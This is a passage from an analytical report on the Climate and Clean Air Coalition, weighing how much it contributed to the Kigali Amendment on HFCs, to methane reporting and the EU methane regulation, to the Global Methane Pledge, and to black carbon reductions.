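These are mostly the right questions. The last has become more important since the coalition launched its accelerator. If the teams it pays for leave when the funding ends, a country could be left with another good plan and nobody to carry it out.

The evaluation had to be done by consultants who had not worked on the coalition's projects, and they had to keep interviews confidential. They also had to list any comments on their draft that they rejected, with reasons, so readers could see where others had disagreed. But the report needed approval from an evaluation manager appointed by UNEP, which hosts the coalition's secretariat. The consultants were told to interview mainly the secretariat, board members, project staff, partners and others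 with a stake in the projects. The list does not mention people who opposed a law, or officials in countries that received no help.

The evaluators also had little time to cover nearly 200 projects. UNEP planned two and a half months of work for the senior consultant and a main report of no more than 30 pages. Most of the projects had not finished, so the evaluators could judge the plans but would have seen few of the resulting laws. With so little time, they would probably have learned more from studying two or three well-chosen countries than from surveying all 91.

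In a second advertisement, UNEP (2025) sought a junior consultant for four months of work, with applications closing on 3 October 2025. On that timetable, the evaluation should have been ready in the first half of 2026. As of December 2026, no finished report appears to be public, and there seems to be no other independent evaluation of the whole coalition.

Reviews by individual donors may be another source. Britain and Sweden contribute to the trust fund and routinely review the aid programmes they pay for. A donor can ask for project documents that are left out of annual reports, including records of when a government first asked for help and first drafted a law.

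## HFCs: did the coalition help bring about the Kigali Amendment?

The Kigali Amendment is probably the most important result the coalition claims to have helped produce. In October 2016 the amendment added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 ozone treaty. The coalition says in *How the CCAC rallied support for the Kigali Amendment* (2019) that its partners worked together to get it passed. This claim is easier to check than one about a national plan, because negotiators and scholars have described the talks in detail. Their accounts suggest that the coalition helped a little, mostly near the end, and that the United States, China and India did much more to decide the outcome.

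### What governments agreed

The amendment limits how much HFC each country may produce and consume, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. Each limit is a percentage of the country's baseline, which is its average HFC use in certain earlier years plus an allowance for HCFCs, the older refrigerants that HFCs were replacing. The amounts are weighted by how much each gas warms the climate, so switching to an HFC that warms it less counts as a cut.

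| Group | Baseline years | First limit | Later cuts | Final cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–2013 | 10% cut in 2019 | 40% in 2024, 70% in 2029, 80% in 2034 | 85% in 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–2013 | 5% cut in 2020 | 35% in 2025, then as above | 85% in 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–2022 | Freeze in 2024 | 10% in 2029, 30% in 2035, 50% in 2040 | 80% in 2045 |
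| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2024–2026 | Freeze in 2028 | 10% in 2032, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2042 | 85% in 2047 |

The HCFC allowance makes the early limits loose for developing countries, which may add 65% of their HCFC baseline to their average HFC use. Suppose a country used 80 units of HFCs a year in 2020–2022 and has an HCFC baseline of 40. Its limit from 2024 is 80 + 0.65 × 40 = 106 units, so it can increase its use by almost a third under the "freeze". Even after the 10% cut in 2029, the limit is about 95. This helps explain the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA)'s complaint that 82% of national HFC plans so far allow consumption to grow until at least 2029.

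Richer countries help pay for the transition through the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. The fund has approved the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries, worth US$174.5 million, according to *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), a briefing by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office. In November 2026 the parties agreed on US$695 million for all the fund's work in 2027–2029, including US$335 million carried over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat calls this adequate, but it is roughly half of what the treaty's expert panel thought necessary. The panel had estimated a need of US$1.23 billion to US$1.69 billion, allAfrica reported during the talks.

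Trade rules give countries a reason to join. From 2033, parties to the amendment may not trade HFCs with non-parties, so a non-party that imports its refrigerants would struggle to service its existing equipment. By 18 November 2026, 176 of the Montreal Protocol's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). China, India and the United States have all ratified it.

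### Avoided warming and the trend so far

The Ozone Secretariat expects the amendment to prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of emissions (in carbon dioxide equivalent) by 2050. This would avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. Most of the benefit comes late because annual HFC emissions would otherwise have kept growing with demand for cooling, from 1.45 billion tonnes in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

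An industry body's page, *Kigali Amendment*, gives official estimates that HFCs would cause 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100 without controls, but 0.04°C with the amendment. The difference of about 0.26–0.46°C overstates the amendment's effect, because some governments were already restricting HFCs under their own laws.

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. In developing countries they peaked in 2022. A July 2026 draft of the Ozone Secretariat's briefing called this a significant achievement because those countries did not yet have any duty to cut. But for most of them, using more HFCs in 2020–2022 raised their baseline and so loosened their limits for decades. Some companies may have produced or stockpiled extra gas in those years, in which case part of the fall was a return to normal.

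Emissions also lag behind consumption, because gas sold today can leak out of an air conditioner ten years from now. A peak in consumption is therefore good news about future emissions, but current emissions could still be rising.

Emissions of HFC-23 suggest that even a binding treaty can have gaps in enforcement. The gas is mostly a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and the amendment has required parties to destroy as much of it as possible since 2020. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) estimates from measurements of the air that global emissions fell 19%, from 17,300 tonnes in 2019 to 14,000 in 2023. The 2023 figure is still five times what countries had reported for 2021. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the planet as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the 2023 emissions were equivalent to about 200 million tonnes. In November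 2026 the parties responded by encouraging countries to share measurements voluntarily and asking for more analysis.

### Seven years of negotiation

The proposal to use the ozone treaty is older than the coalition. In 2008 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US campaign group, was one of the first to suggest it, according to *10 Years After Kigali*, by NRDC staff members Kaur, Doniger and colleagues (2026). Two island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, formally proposed an amendment in 2009, and the United States, Canada and Mexico put forward their own version in 2010.

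China, India and other large developing countries objected that an ozone treaty had no authority over gases that do not harm the ozone layer. For several years the parties could not even agree to set up a negotiating group.

The first big change came in June 2013, when Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to work together on phasing down HFCs through the Montreal Protocol. *Growing Apart* (Yang 2023) explains China's shift using interviews and observation at treaty meetings. China exported air conditioners, refrigerators and the gases inside them, so foreign rules affected its companies. The EU had banned HFC-134a in new car models in 2011, and several Chinese chemical firms had agreed to make alternatives with Western companies before the presidents met. The industry still did not want limits soon, and the government's decision surprised it.

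India moved later. Its manufacturers sold mainly at home, so they had less reason to worry about foreign rules. In 2013 its government agreed only to consider controls, then opposed putting them on the agenda at that year's treaty meeting. Narendra Modi became prime minister in May 2014. US officials linked possible investment in India's power sector to a climate agreement, and India accepted HFC controls that September. Yang's interviewees also described Indian fears of falling behind China in markets, technology and funding.

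In November 2015, in Dubai, the parties agreed to work towards an amendment in 2016. The main dispute was now over how fast to cut HFCs. The treaty's expert panel estimated that North America's proposed schedule for developing countries would prevent about 76 billion tonnes of emissions by 2050, while India's would prevent about 26 billion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016). India had proposed a freeze in 2031, while Chinese industry mostly wanted one in 2027–2029, or at least after 2024.

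The final meeting, in Kigali, nearly failed. On Thursday night negotiators stopped work before discussing several critical issues, and many lost hope. The more than 40 ministers there settled much of the deal in private meetings on Friday. Down To Earth's *Differentiated and legally binding*, an Indian account, gives most weight to a meeting between US Secretary of State John Kerry and India's environment minister, Anil Dave. India accepted a 2024–2026 baseline, and developed countries agreed to cut their HFCs by 70% by 2029. China accepted a freeze in 2024, earlier than its industry wanted. The parties adopted the amendment just before seven on Saturday morning.

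### What the coalition did

The coalition's HFC initiative had 59 members and set out to support an ambitious amendment. According to the Climate Initiatives Platform's *HFCs Initiative*, the coalition paid for inventories of HFC use, demonstrated alternative technologies, and organised conferences and case studies. Inventories could matter to the negotiations because a government needs to know how much HFC it uses to work out what a proposed limit would cost. Demonstrations could answer the common objection that alternatives were unsafe, expensive or unsuitable for hot countries.

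The platform lists the initiative's goal as "achieved in 2016" and its method of tracking progress as annual reports to the coalition. Calling the goal achieved is generous to one initiative, although its stated aim was only to support the Kigali Amendment.

Other organisations were paying for larger demonstrations. Between 2011 and 2013 Chinese manufacturers received about US$53 million from the Multilateral Fund, mostly to convert production lines to propane, a refrigerant that barely warms the climate. By 2015 they could make four to five million propane air conditioners a year. In India, the manufacturer Godrej and Boyce built a propane production line with help from Germany's development agency. These factories offered proof that alternatives worked, although small shops and cold stores would still have needed examples of their own.

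The coalition's most visible political act was a special ministerial session in Vienna on 21 July 2016, during a round of the treaty talks. Ministers and senior representatives of 25 countries took part, according to UNEP's *Reducing Hydrofluorocarbons via the Montreal Protocol is the most significant climate action* (2016). In the coalition's *Vienna Communiqué* (2016), they called for an amendment by October with "an early freeze and rapid action to phase down HFCs". They also recognised that the Multilateral Fund would need more money, and urged the bodies that set safety standards to accommodate new refrigerants.

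### Whether it made a difference

The coalition did not start the process, since the first proposals for an amendment came three years before it was founded. It could in principle have influenced the agreement between Obama and Xi in 2013, 16 months after its launch. But China was not a partner, and India joined only in 2019. These were the two countries whose objections mattered most, and a group of governments that already favoured an amendment was not well placed to win them over.

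The Vienna session came eight months after the parties had set the goal of agreeing on an amendment in 2016. At most, it helped them meet that goal or reach a stronger deal. This could still have been useful, because negotiating deadlines can easily slip.

Little in the amendment can be traced to the coalition, either. Its ministers asked for an early freeze but named no year, baseline or percentage. The most distinctive part of the deal, the two schedules for developing countries, came out of bargaining between governments, and India had long wanted different treatment from China. Other groups were making similar demands. G7 environment ministers had called for an amendment earlier in 2016 (Down To Earth, *G7 meeting stresses the need for HFC amendment*). At a meeting hosted by Kerry on 22 September, leaders of more than 100 countries also asked for an early freeze (IISD, 2016).

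The Vienna session may have helped to build this larger group. Early drafts of the September declaration, or a list showing that the coalition's ministers recruited other signatories, would be evidence that it did. Without such evidence, American diplomacy explains both events at least as well. The United States helped to found the coalition and had its own long campaign for the amendment, so some of the coalition's apparent influence was probably American influence exercised through it.

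Accounts from outside the coalition mostly do not mention it. In its closing analysis of the Kigali meeting, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin credits ministers, private talks, a few persistent delegates and the September declaration, but not the coalition. Yang does not mention it either. This is fairly strong evidence that the coalition did not drive China's and India's decisions, though Yang did not try to explain how smaller countries decided.

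The European Commission (2016) is a partial exception. It reported after the Vienna talks that the EU's climate commissioner had met the coalition's ministers to push for an ambitious deal, but the commissioner credited the High Ambition Coalition, a separate group formed around the Paris climate talks. The Commission is also a partner in the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, so it was not wholly independent.

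The coalition may also have mattered through its members. Yang counts IGSD, Durwood Zaelke's institute, among the research groups whose analysis was indispensable to India. But according to Scientific American, Zaelke had worked on the HFC amendment since island states first proposed it, so he would very probably have continued without the coalition. IGSD itself credits a dozen scientific papers with persuading sceptics among the negotiators. The coalition's 2026 account of its cooling work notes that it later received an Ozone Political Leadership Award. The award suggests people in the field valued its role, but does not show what would have happened without the coalition.

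The amendment would probably have passed without the coalition, but perhaps later, and even a small chance that the coalition sped it up could matter a lot. Avoiding 80 billion tonnes over about 30 years averages 2.7 billion tonnes a year. If there was a 5% chance that the coalition brought the whole schedule forward by one year, its expected contribution was about 130 million tonnes. The coalition allocated US$65 million to projects on all pollutants from 2012 to 2021, which would come to about 50 cents for each of those tonnes.

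The 5% is invented, and many other participants could make the same calculation about themselves. But the assumed delay of one year may be too short. The parties adopted the amendment 24 days before Donald Trump won the US presidential election, and his first administration never sent it to the Senate. If the Kigali meeting had failed, the next chance with strong American backing might have been years away. This is the best argument that the coalition mattered, but it depends on whether the Vienna session helped keep the negotiations on schedule, and the public evidence does not show whether it did.

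### Who has cut HFCs since

The amendment is only one cause of the cuts since 2016, and it is not the main one everywhere. The EU had already passed a law in 2014 to phase down HFCs. According to the industry page, its consumption in 2023 was about 43% of what the amendment allowed. The 2023 limit was 90% of the baseline, so the EU was using about 39% of its baseline, well below the 60% allowed from 2024. The treaty did not force these cuts, although it may make it harder for a future European government to reverse them.

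The US Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act in December 2020, almost two years before the United States ratified the amendment. The act requires an 85% cut in HFCs by 2036, on nearly the same timetable as the amendment. The legal duty to make the cuts therefore comes from domestic law, but Congress took their size and pace largely from Kigali. American chemical companies that sold alternatives to HFCs also supported the law.

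US implementation has since become less certain. In 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed relaxing or delaying some of its rules on which refrigerants new equipment may contain. The agency cannot repeal the separate national limits on supply, which are written into the act. If those limits hold but the equipment rules weaken, companies will keep installing machines that need scarce refrigerants, and servicing them will become more expensive. As of October 2026 the United States was still a party to the amendment.

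The amendment has probably made the most difference in developing countries that had no HFC law of their own, because it gave them a limit, a duty to report and money for a plan. The Ozone Secretariat says that almost all parties have met their first targets. In December 2025, EIA (2025) found that the latest reported consumption was above baseline in 14 of the 122 countries with data. Some of those figures were for 2023, before the freeze began, so not all 14 had broken a rule.

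The coalition's own projects have played a much smaller part. They include digital systems for tracking refrigerants, demonstrations of efficient equipment, and help with appliance standards and national cooling plans. Better tracking can expose illegal imports and show whether a country is meeting its limit, but it cuts emissions only if customs officers, technicians or companies act on the information. The coalition has not published a figure for the HFC emissions these projects have prevented, and the projects' effect would be hard to separate from that of the Multilateral Fund, which often supports the same ministries.

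Other programmes put more money into cooling than the coalition did. The Kigali Cooling Efficiency Program, a philanthropic fund, granted US$50 million for projects in 57 countries in its first four years. It supported 21 appliance standards and labelling programmes, nine national cooling plans and US$600 million in investment, according to SEforALL's *Chilling Prospects 2022*. The word "supported" is as weak here as in the coalition's reports, because it includes standards that governments had only proposed. Still, with a programme this size working only on cooling, the coalition is unlikely to have been responsible for much of the later progress.

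UNEP ran a separate project on efficient cooling from 2017 to 2022 in 15 countries, including China, India, Ghana and Rwanda. When it ended, UNEP's evaluation office had two consultants, Wong and Katsigris (2024), assess the project's performance, its actual and potential effects, and whether those effects would last (UNEP 2024). No comparable evaluation of the coalition's HFC work appears to be public. Evaluators could start with the countries where both the coalition and the project worked, and ask officials which standards or customs systems they would have introduced without either.

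### Why the treaty mattered

Unlike the coalition, the Montreal Protocol already had a large fund, a panel of technical experts, a procedure for dealing with missed targets and nearly thirty years of experience. Campaigners for an amendment needed to persuade governments to add one more family of gases to the protocol, which is much easier than designing and ratifying a new treaty.

HFCs also suited the treaty unusually well. A fairly small number of chemical plants make them, so governments can control supply at factories and ports. About two-thirds of world production was in China at the time. Substitutes existed for many uses, and some companies that sold HFCs could profit from selling the replacements.

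A country that has ratified the Kigali Amendment remains bound by it even if its ministers lose interest in HFCs, and it must give a year's notice to leave. A voluntary group may therefore achieve most when a binding treaty can take over its aim, because a brief period of political attention can then produce lasting rules. Governments have no equivalent treaty for methane.

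## Methane: company reporting, the global pledge and emissions

No treaty has taken over the coalition's aims on methane, so it has worked through oil and gas companies, national governments and a political pledge. It has reported only tiny cuts from this work. It can more credibly claim to have influenced the EU's methane law, which uses a method of measuring leaks that the coalition helped develop.

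### Emissions and concentrations since 2012

The air contained about 1,819 parts per billion (ppb) of methane in 2012, when the coalition began, according to the World Meteorological Organization. The level had risen almost 7% by 2024, to about 1,942 ppb, and it rose again in 2025, according to *The Secretary-General's call to action on methane* (Logan, 2026), written for the UN.

Emissions have grown too. Estimates based on air measurements put total emissions, including those from wetlands and other natural sources, at about 575 million tonnes a year in the 2010s and 608 million in 2020. Human-caused emissions were about 352 million tonnes in 2020, according to the *Global Methane Status Report 2025* (2025), which the coalition produced with UNEP. Under existing laws, they would reach 369 million tonnes in 2030.

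Methane has therefore increased throughout the coalition's existence. It might have increased faster without the coalition, so the increase alone does not show that the coalition had no effect.

Methane concentrations would have kept rising after 2012 even if emissions had stayed at that year's level. The concentration was growing by about 6 ppb a year in 2012 because sources were adding more methane than the atmosphere was breaking down. With constant emissions, this growth would have slowed gradually but still added about 45 ppb by 2024, more than a third of the actual rise of 123 ppb.

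Forecasts of methane emissions have also fallen. When governments negotiated the Global Methane Pledge in 2021, modellers expected human-caused emissions to reach 383 million tonnes in 2030, 14 million more than they expect now. The coalition and UNEP attribute the drop to new waste rules in Europe and North America and slow growth in gas markets. This supports the sceptics, since the coalition itself credits mostly national policy and markets.

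A global total can also hide opposite trends. In eastern and central China, methane emissions grew more slowly in 2019–2024 than in the 2010s, probably because growth in coal mine emissions slowed while livestock emissions continued to rise, according to *Satellite-based emissions estimate indicates progress toward China's methane mitigation goals* (2026). Worldwide, coal emissions have been roughly flat, but livestock emissions have grown by 2.8% a year. Total emissions could therefore rise even if a programme for mines succeeded.

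The same satellite study put human-caused emissions in that part of China at 47.4 million tonnes a year, about 7 million tonnes (13%) below the figures in emission inventories. With a gap that large for part of one country, nobody could see the coalition's effect in the global figures, even if it had prevented several hundred thousand tonnes a year. The coalition's contribution has to be traced through particular companies, laws and projects.

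### The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership

Oil and gas companies leak methane and also release some on purpose, for example to relieve pressure. Until recently, most estimated these emissions and seldom measured them. In 2014, UNEP and the coalition set up the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership, a voluntary scheme to help companies find and report their methane emissions.

Ten companies had joined by 2017, and together they produced 12.5% of the world's oil and gas, according to the coalition's *Annual Report 2016-2017* (2017). They promised to survey nine common sources of methane, such as compressor seals, storage tanks and leaking joints, and to report what they found. By that year they had surveyed 50 operations in nine countries, and the coalition had published ten technical guides on dealing with these sources.

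The scheme had obvious weaknesses. The promise covered only "participating operations", so a company with 40 gas fields could enter only its five best-run ones. The 12.5% figure included everything the companies produced, so it overstated how much of the industry the surveys covered. A large release from a source that was not on the list, such as a flare that had gone out, might never appear in a report. A company that found high emissions had no duty to reduce them.

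In 2020 UNEP and its partners replaced the scheme with a stricter one, OGMP 2.0. It covers assets a company runs itself and those it partly owns but others run. Companies report at one of five levels:

| Level | What the company reports |
|---|---|
| 1 | One total for an asset or a country |
| 2 | Totals for broad categories, such as leaks, venting and flaring |
| 3 | Emissions from each type of source, which may rely on generic emission factors |
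| 4 | Emissions from each type of source, based on direct measurements |
| 5 | As level 4, plus measurements of the whole site to check the result |

An emission factor is a standard figure for how much a piece of equipment emits. Suppose a gas plant has 2,000 valves and the emission factor for a valve is 10 kg of methane a year. At level 3, the operator reports 20 tonnes. At level 4, it measures the valves and finds 14 tonnes, because it maintains them well. At level 5, it flies a drone over the site and finds 60 tonnes. The operator has to look for the other 46 tonnes, and may discover that someone left a hatch open on a storage tank.

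At level 3, nobody would have known about the hatch. Repairing valves would not have lowered the company's reported emissions either, which is the same problem as with counting cows. The higher levels fix both problems, so they improve on the original partnership. Companies have three years after joining to report direct measurements for assets they operate and five years for other assets, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1787* (2024).

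OGMP 2.0 had over 115 member companies by the time the EU adopted that law. Its members now produce 42% of the world's oil and gas, according to the European Commission's *Methane emissions*. But in 2025 UNEP found that real-world measurements covered about a third of the industry's methane emissions, as reported in Down To Earth's *Global Methane Status Report warns of rising emissions*.

Better measurement does not ensure that anyone fixes the leaks. In 2020 the EU set up the International Methane Emissions Observatory with UNEP, the coalition and the International Energy Agency. The observatory uses satellites to find large releases and alerts those responsible. By February 2026 it had sent more than 5,000 alerts across 33 countries, but Logan puts the response rate in 2025 at only 12%, and a response does not always lead to a repair.

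### What the reported tonnes amount to

The coalition reported that the oil and gas sector had cut methane emissions by 14,103 tonnes in 2015 and 12,668 tonnes in 2016–2017. The 2015 figure is about 0.004% of the 352 million tonnes of methane that human activity emitted in 2020.

It is fairer to compare the ten companies' cut with their own emissions than with the global total. The coalition estimated that oil and gas caused about 22% of human-caused methane emissions in 2015, or roughly 77 million tonnes. If the companies' share of these emissions matched their share of output, they emitted about 9.6 million tonnes and cut 0.15% of it. This is a rough estimate, because Shell and Repsol joined only in 2016 and large international companies may leak less than average. Even if the companies emitted only a tenth as much, the cut would be about 1.5%.

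It is also unclear how many of these tonnes were saved because of the partnership. The coalition estimated that companies could avoid 40–50% of the industry's methane emissions at no net cost, so some companies would presumably have made the repairs anyway. The second figure may also include savings that began in 2015 and continued, in which case adding the two figures would count some repairs twice.

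The cuts cost the coalition little. By 2017 it had approved US$4.1 million for all its oil and gas work. If the partnership caused both cuts in full and they do not overlap, this comes to about US$150 per tonne of methane, or US$5.50 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent over a century. If it caused only a quarter of the cuts, the second figure rises to about US$22. Companies also paid for the repairs, so the full cost was higher.

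A comparison with coal offers some indirect evidence that the partnership helped. According to the coalition, action on coal mine methane lags well behind action on oil and gas, partly because mining companies have had no global voluntary scheme. But the gap may have other causes. Gas companies can often sell the methane they save, while much of the methane from coal mines is too diluted with air to sell. Australia and China, both large coal producers, have recently begun to regulate coal mine methane without such a scheme.

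### How the method entered EU law

The partnership probably mattered more as a trial run for regulation. Before 2024 the EU had no specific law on methane from the energy sector. Many member states still estimated their emissions from coal, oil and gas with the simplest method the IPCC recommends for national inventories, which uses standard emission factors.

The EU methane regulation adopted in June 2024 requires companies to measure and report their emissions, repair leaks and limit venting and flaring. It also sets reporting requirements for imported oil, gas and coal, which the coalition's status report describes as the world's first methane standard for imports. These requirements could have large effects abroad because the EU imports more fossil energy than anyone else.

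EU lawmakers wrote in the regulation's recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, that it "builds on the relevant parts of the OGMP 2.0 framework". They based the reporting deadlines on the partnership's approach and required site measurements similar to those at level 5. They also suggested that regulators could use the partnership's guidance and reporting templates as reference criteria.

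This is some of the best evidence that the coalition's work has changed a law. Officials named the method, which shows they knew about it. The timing also fits, because the original partnership began seven years before the Commission proposed the regulation in 2021.

The coalition deserves only part of the credit, however. It helped to create the partnership in 2014, but the lawmakers drew on the 2020 version and described it as UNEP's. The European Commission sat on the partnership's board, so it helped to shape the method that it later proposed to make compulsory. The EU had published a methane strategy in October 2020, and its officials would probably have written a law without the partnership, though they might have chosen a weaker method or taken longer to agree on one. Many European companies had already joined OGMP 2.0, which probably made its method easier to accept.

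The recitals link the partnership mainly to the measurement rules. Its influence on the duties to repair leaks and limit venting, which cut emissions more directly, is less clear.

Even a small share of the regulation's effect could exceed the cuts the partnership reported. Suppose, for illustration, that the regulation eventually prevents a million tonnes of methane emissions a year inside and outside the EU. If 2% of that reduction would not have happened without the partnership's earlier work, its contribution would be 20,000 tonnes a year, more than the cut it reported for 2015.

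### The delay to the EU's import rules

The EU has since agreed to delay the import rules, the part of the law with the greatest potential effect abroad. In October 2026 the Commission proposed postponing some of the importers' duties by one year. The European Parliament wanted three years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament backs methane rules deadline for fossil imports* (2026). In November the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, agreed on two years.

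Importers' monitoring and reporting requirements will start in January 2029 instead of January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026). Importers and EU producers will have until August 2030, instead of August 2028, to start reporting how much methane they emit per unit of energy. The Commission must review the regulation by January 2028, a year before the importers' requirements start, so there will be another opportunity to change them.

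Importers had warned that they might not find enough fuel that met the rules, while conflict in the Middle East was pushing up prices. Industry and producer countries had also strongly opposed the import requirements, according to *The Methane Regulation has been postponed*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS. The Parliament approved the deal on 26 November by 341 votes to 224, but the Council still had to endorse it, The Brussels Times reported in *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026).

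The delay could add far more methane to the atmosphere than the partnership has reported cutting. If the import rules alone would have prevented half a million tonnes a year, postponing them by two years would add a million tonnes, about 70 times the cut reported for 2015. The method remains in the law, and the delay does not affect the duties to find and repair leaks inside the EU. But a voluntary standard is still vulnerable to changing political priorities after it becomes law.

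### From the 2021 assessment to the Global Methane Pledge

In May 2021 UNEP and the coalition published the *Global Methane Assessment*, led by Drew Shindell. It found that existing technical measures could cut human-caused methane emissions in 2030 by about 30% from the projected level. Broader changes, such as wasting less food and shifting to renewable energy, could bring the total cut to 45%. EU lawmakers later cited its estimate that a 45% cut would avoid 0.3°C of warming by the 2040s.

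US President Joe Biden and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the pledge in September 2021 and launched it at the UN climate conference in Glasgow that November. By 2026, 159 countries and the EU had joined.

The assessment came out only four months before the pledge was announced, and both contain the figure of 30%, but the baselines differ. The assessment's 30% is a cut from the 383 million tonnes then projected for 2030, which would leave 268 million tonnes, about 24% less than in 2020. The pledge's 30% is a cut from the 2020 level, so emissions would have to fall to about 246 million tonnes. The negotiators may have taken the number from the assessment and applied it to a stricter baseline, or they may have chosen a round figure that enough governments would accept.

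Both governments also had their own plans. The EU published its methane strategy seven months before the assessment. The United States had agreed with Canada and Mexico in 2016 to cut methane from oil and gas by 40–45%, and Biden took office in January 2021 intending to restore American climate policy. The EU and the United States had the diplomatic influence to recruit a hundred countries in two months, which the coalition's secretariat did not.

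The coalition's earlier history also suggests that scientific evidence was not enough to produce a global methane target. UNEP listed effective methane measures in its 2011 assessment, but no target followed for ten years. In 2016, ministers from 21 countries called methane from oil and gas "the next big climate opportunity" and agreed to adopt strategies or rules to reduce it, but this did not lead to a global target either. The main change in 2021 was that the United States and the European Union both wanted one.

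Some kind of methane pledge would therefore probably have been made without the coalition. The assessment may have made it more ambitious, or helped extend it beyond oil and gas to farming and waste. The assessment also gave diplomats an answer to governments that doubted a 30% cut was possible. Minutes or drafts from the summer of 2021 could show whether negotiators used it this way. The coalition's later work as the pledge's secretariat is easier to verify, but it doesn't show that the coalition helped bring the pledge about.

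The pledge aims to cut emissions to 30% below the 2020 level by 2030, but current laws would leave them about 5% above it. If countries carried out all their climate pledges and methane plans, emissions would fall to as much as 8% below the 2020 level, according to the 2025 status report. IIASA's *Getting back on track to reduce methane emissions* (October 2026), by many of the same modellers, raised this estimate to 11%. It estimated that a 22% cut was possible at fairly low cost, but that a 30% cut would require almost all the reductions existing technology can achieve by 2030. Three of the five largest emitters, China, India and Russia, have not joined the pledge.

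India and Russia do belong to the coalition, which shows how little membership requires. Still, the status report estimates that the plans, if governments carry them out, would reduce emissions in 2030 by up to 42 million tonnes compared with existing laws. Most of that is still a forecast, but if the coalition's assessments, roadmaps and grants were responsible for even 1% of the 42 million tonnes, its contribution would be 420,000 tonnes a year, about 30 times the cut reported for 2015.

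### Helping governments regulate oil and gas

The energy sector offers the largest and cheapest methane cuts. Known technology could remove 131 million tonnes in 2030, 94 million of them from this sector, at a cost of 2–4% of its 2023 income. Yet by June 2025 only 35 countries had included measures on methane from fossil fuels in their latest climate pledges, compared with 115 for waste and 85 for farming. Companies have the money and equipment to make the cuts, but regulation is often missing.

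Norway shows how much regulation can achieve. It banned routine flaring, the regular burning of unwanted gas, in 1971 and began taxing methane from oil and gas production in 1991. It now emits some of the least methane per unit of oil and gas in the world. According to Logan, the industry's global methane emissions would fall by about 90% if every country matched Norway's rate. Norway is one of the coalition's main donors, but it adopted these policies decades before the coalition existed, so its record also supports the view that national policy deserves the credit.

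The coalition's programme for fossil fuel regulators tries to help other governments write and enforce such rules. By 2017 the coalition was planning for regulators to advise one another, starting with three jurisdictions in developing countries. It did not launch the present programme with the Clean Air Task Force until 2024, and began operating it in 2025. It has not yet published a measured fall in emissions from this work, which is unsurprising so soon.

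Brazil and Kazakhstan, both coalition partners, are strengthening their methane rules, according to the status report. If the programme helped, its advice should have reached regulators before they chose the main provisions. Satellite data could show whether large releases became less common after the rules took effect.

The programme also addresses a gap in the voluntary partnership. Companies that worry about their reputation have a reason to join, but state-owned companies and those that sell mainly at home may not. A national rule can cover all of them. Enforcement will probably be the harder part, because a regulator with few inspectors may have to rely on figures from the companies it regulates.

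### A food waste pilot in Malaysia

Food buried in landfills rots without oxygen and can release methane for decades. Composting the food, or capturing the gas in closed tanks, avoids most of these emissions. The coalition's waste programme aimed to reduce emissions in at least 100 cities. By 2017 it had approved US$6.3 million for this work, and 73 cities had joined its network. These cities had produced 35 assessments of their waste systems and 18 work plans.

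In Penang, Malaysia, the coalition supported a pilot project to separate and treat food waste. It also tested results-based finance there, which pays for results after a project achieves them. The city completed the pilot, but the coalition's annual report lists it as a change in practice and gives no figure for the methane it avoided. This is disappointing, since paying for results requires measuring them.

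A larger version could noticeably reduce methane emissions. Under the IPCC's standard assumptions, a tonne of food waste in a well-managed landfill eventually produces about 50 kg of methane. A city that kept 100 tonnes of food waste a day out of such a landfill for a year would eventually avoid about 1,800 tonnes of methane, minus any gas the landfill would have captured. Eight such cities would match the cut that the oil and gas companies reported for 2015.

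To repeat the pilot elsewhere, cities need regular collection, a treatment plant and money to run it. Many lack these, and waste emissions are still growing. Even if countries carried out their current plans, the waste sector would emit 3 million tonnes more methane in 2030 than in 2020. In 2025 the coalition announced the No Organic Waste initiative to help countries reduce methane from food and other organic waste. If the initiative publishes measured weights of the waste that cities divert from landfill, it will provide the kind of evidence that is missing for Penang.

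## Black carbon: brick kilns, diesel, stoves and waste burning

Black carbon emissions, unlike methane emissions, have probably fallen since the coalition began. But the largest fall was in China, which is not a partner, and emissions seem to have risen in most of the regions where the coalition runs projects. Its work on black carbon has produced useful standards, training and equipment, but very few measured cuts in emissions.

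### Where emissions fell and where they rose

IGCC, a yearly scientific update on the state of the climate, lists black carbon among the pollutants whose global emissions have fallen. The coalition's *Black carbon* puts global black carbon emissions at about 5.8 million tonnes in 2019.

*The HTAP_v3.2 emission mosaic* (Guizzardi, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) is the source for the regional trends. It combines official inventories from North America, Europe and parts of Asia with estimates made with a single method for the rest of the world. The percentages are for PM10, a category of particles that includes soot, but the paper reports that black carbon followed the same regional trends, with changes of a similar size. The last column shows older estimates for black carbon itself, which the coalition took in 2017 from IIASA, a research institute in Austria.

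| Region | PM10, 2000–2018 | Black carbon, 2000–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia | +66% | +12%, with west and central Asia |
| Africa | +57% | +22% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | +33% | +11% |
| East Asia | −40% | −2%, with south-east Asia and the Pacific |
| North America | −23% | −24%, with Europe |

Every change has the same direction in both columns, but the sizes often differ. Both columns start in 2000, so they include twelve years before the coalition existed. Guizzardi and colleagues have data up to 2020, but that year is a poor end point because the pandemic cut black carbon emissions by 4.6%.

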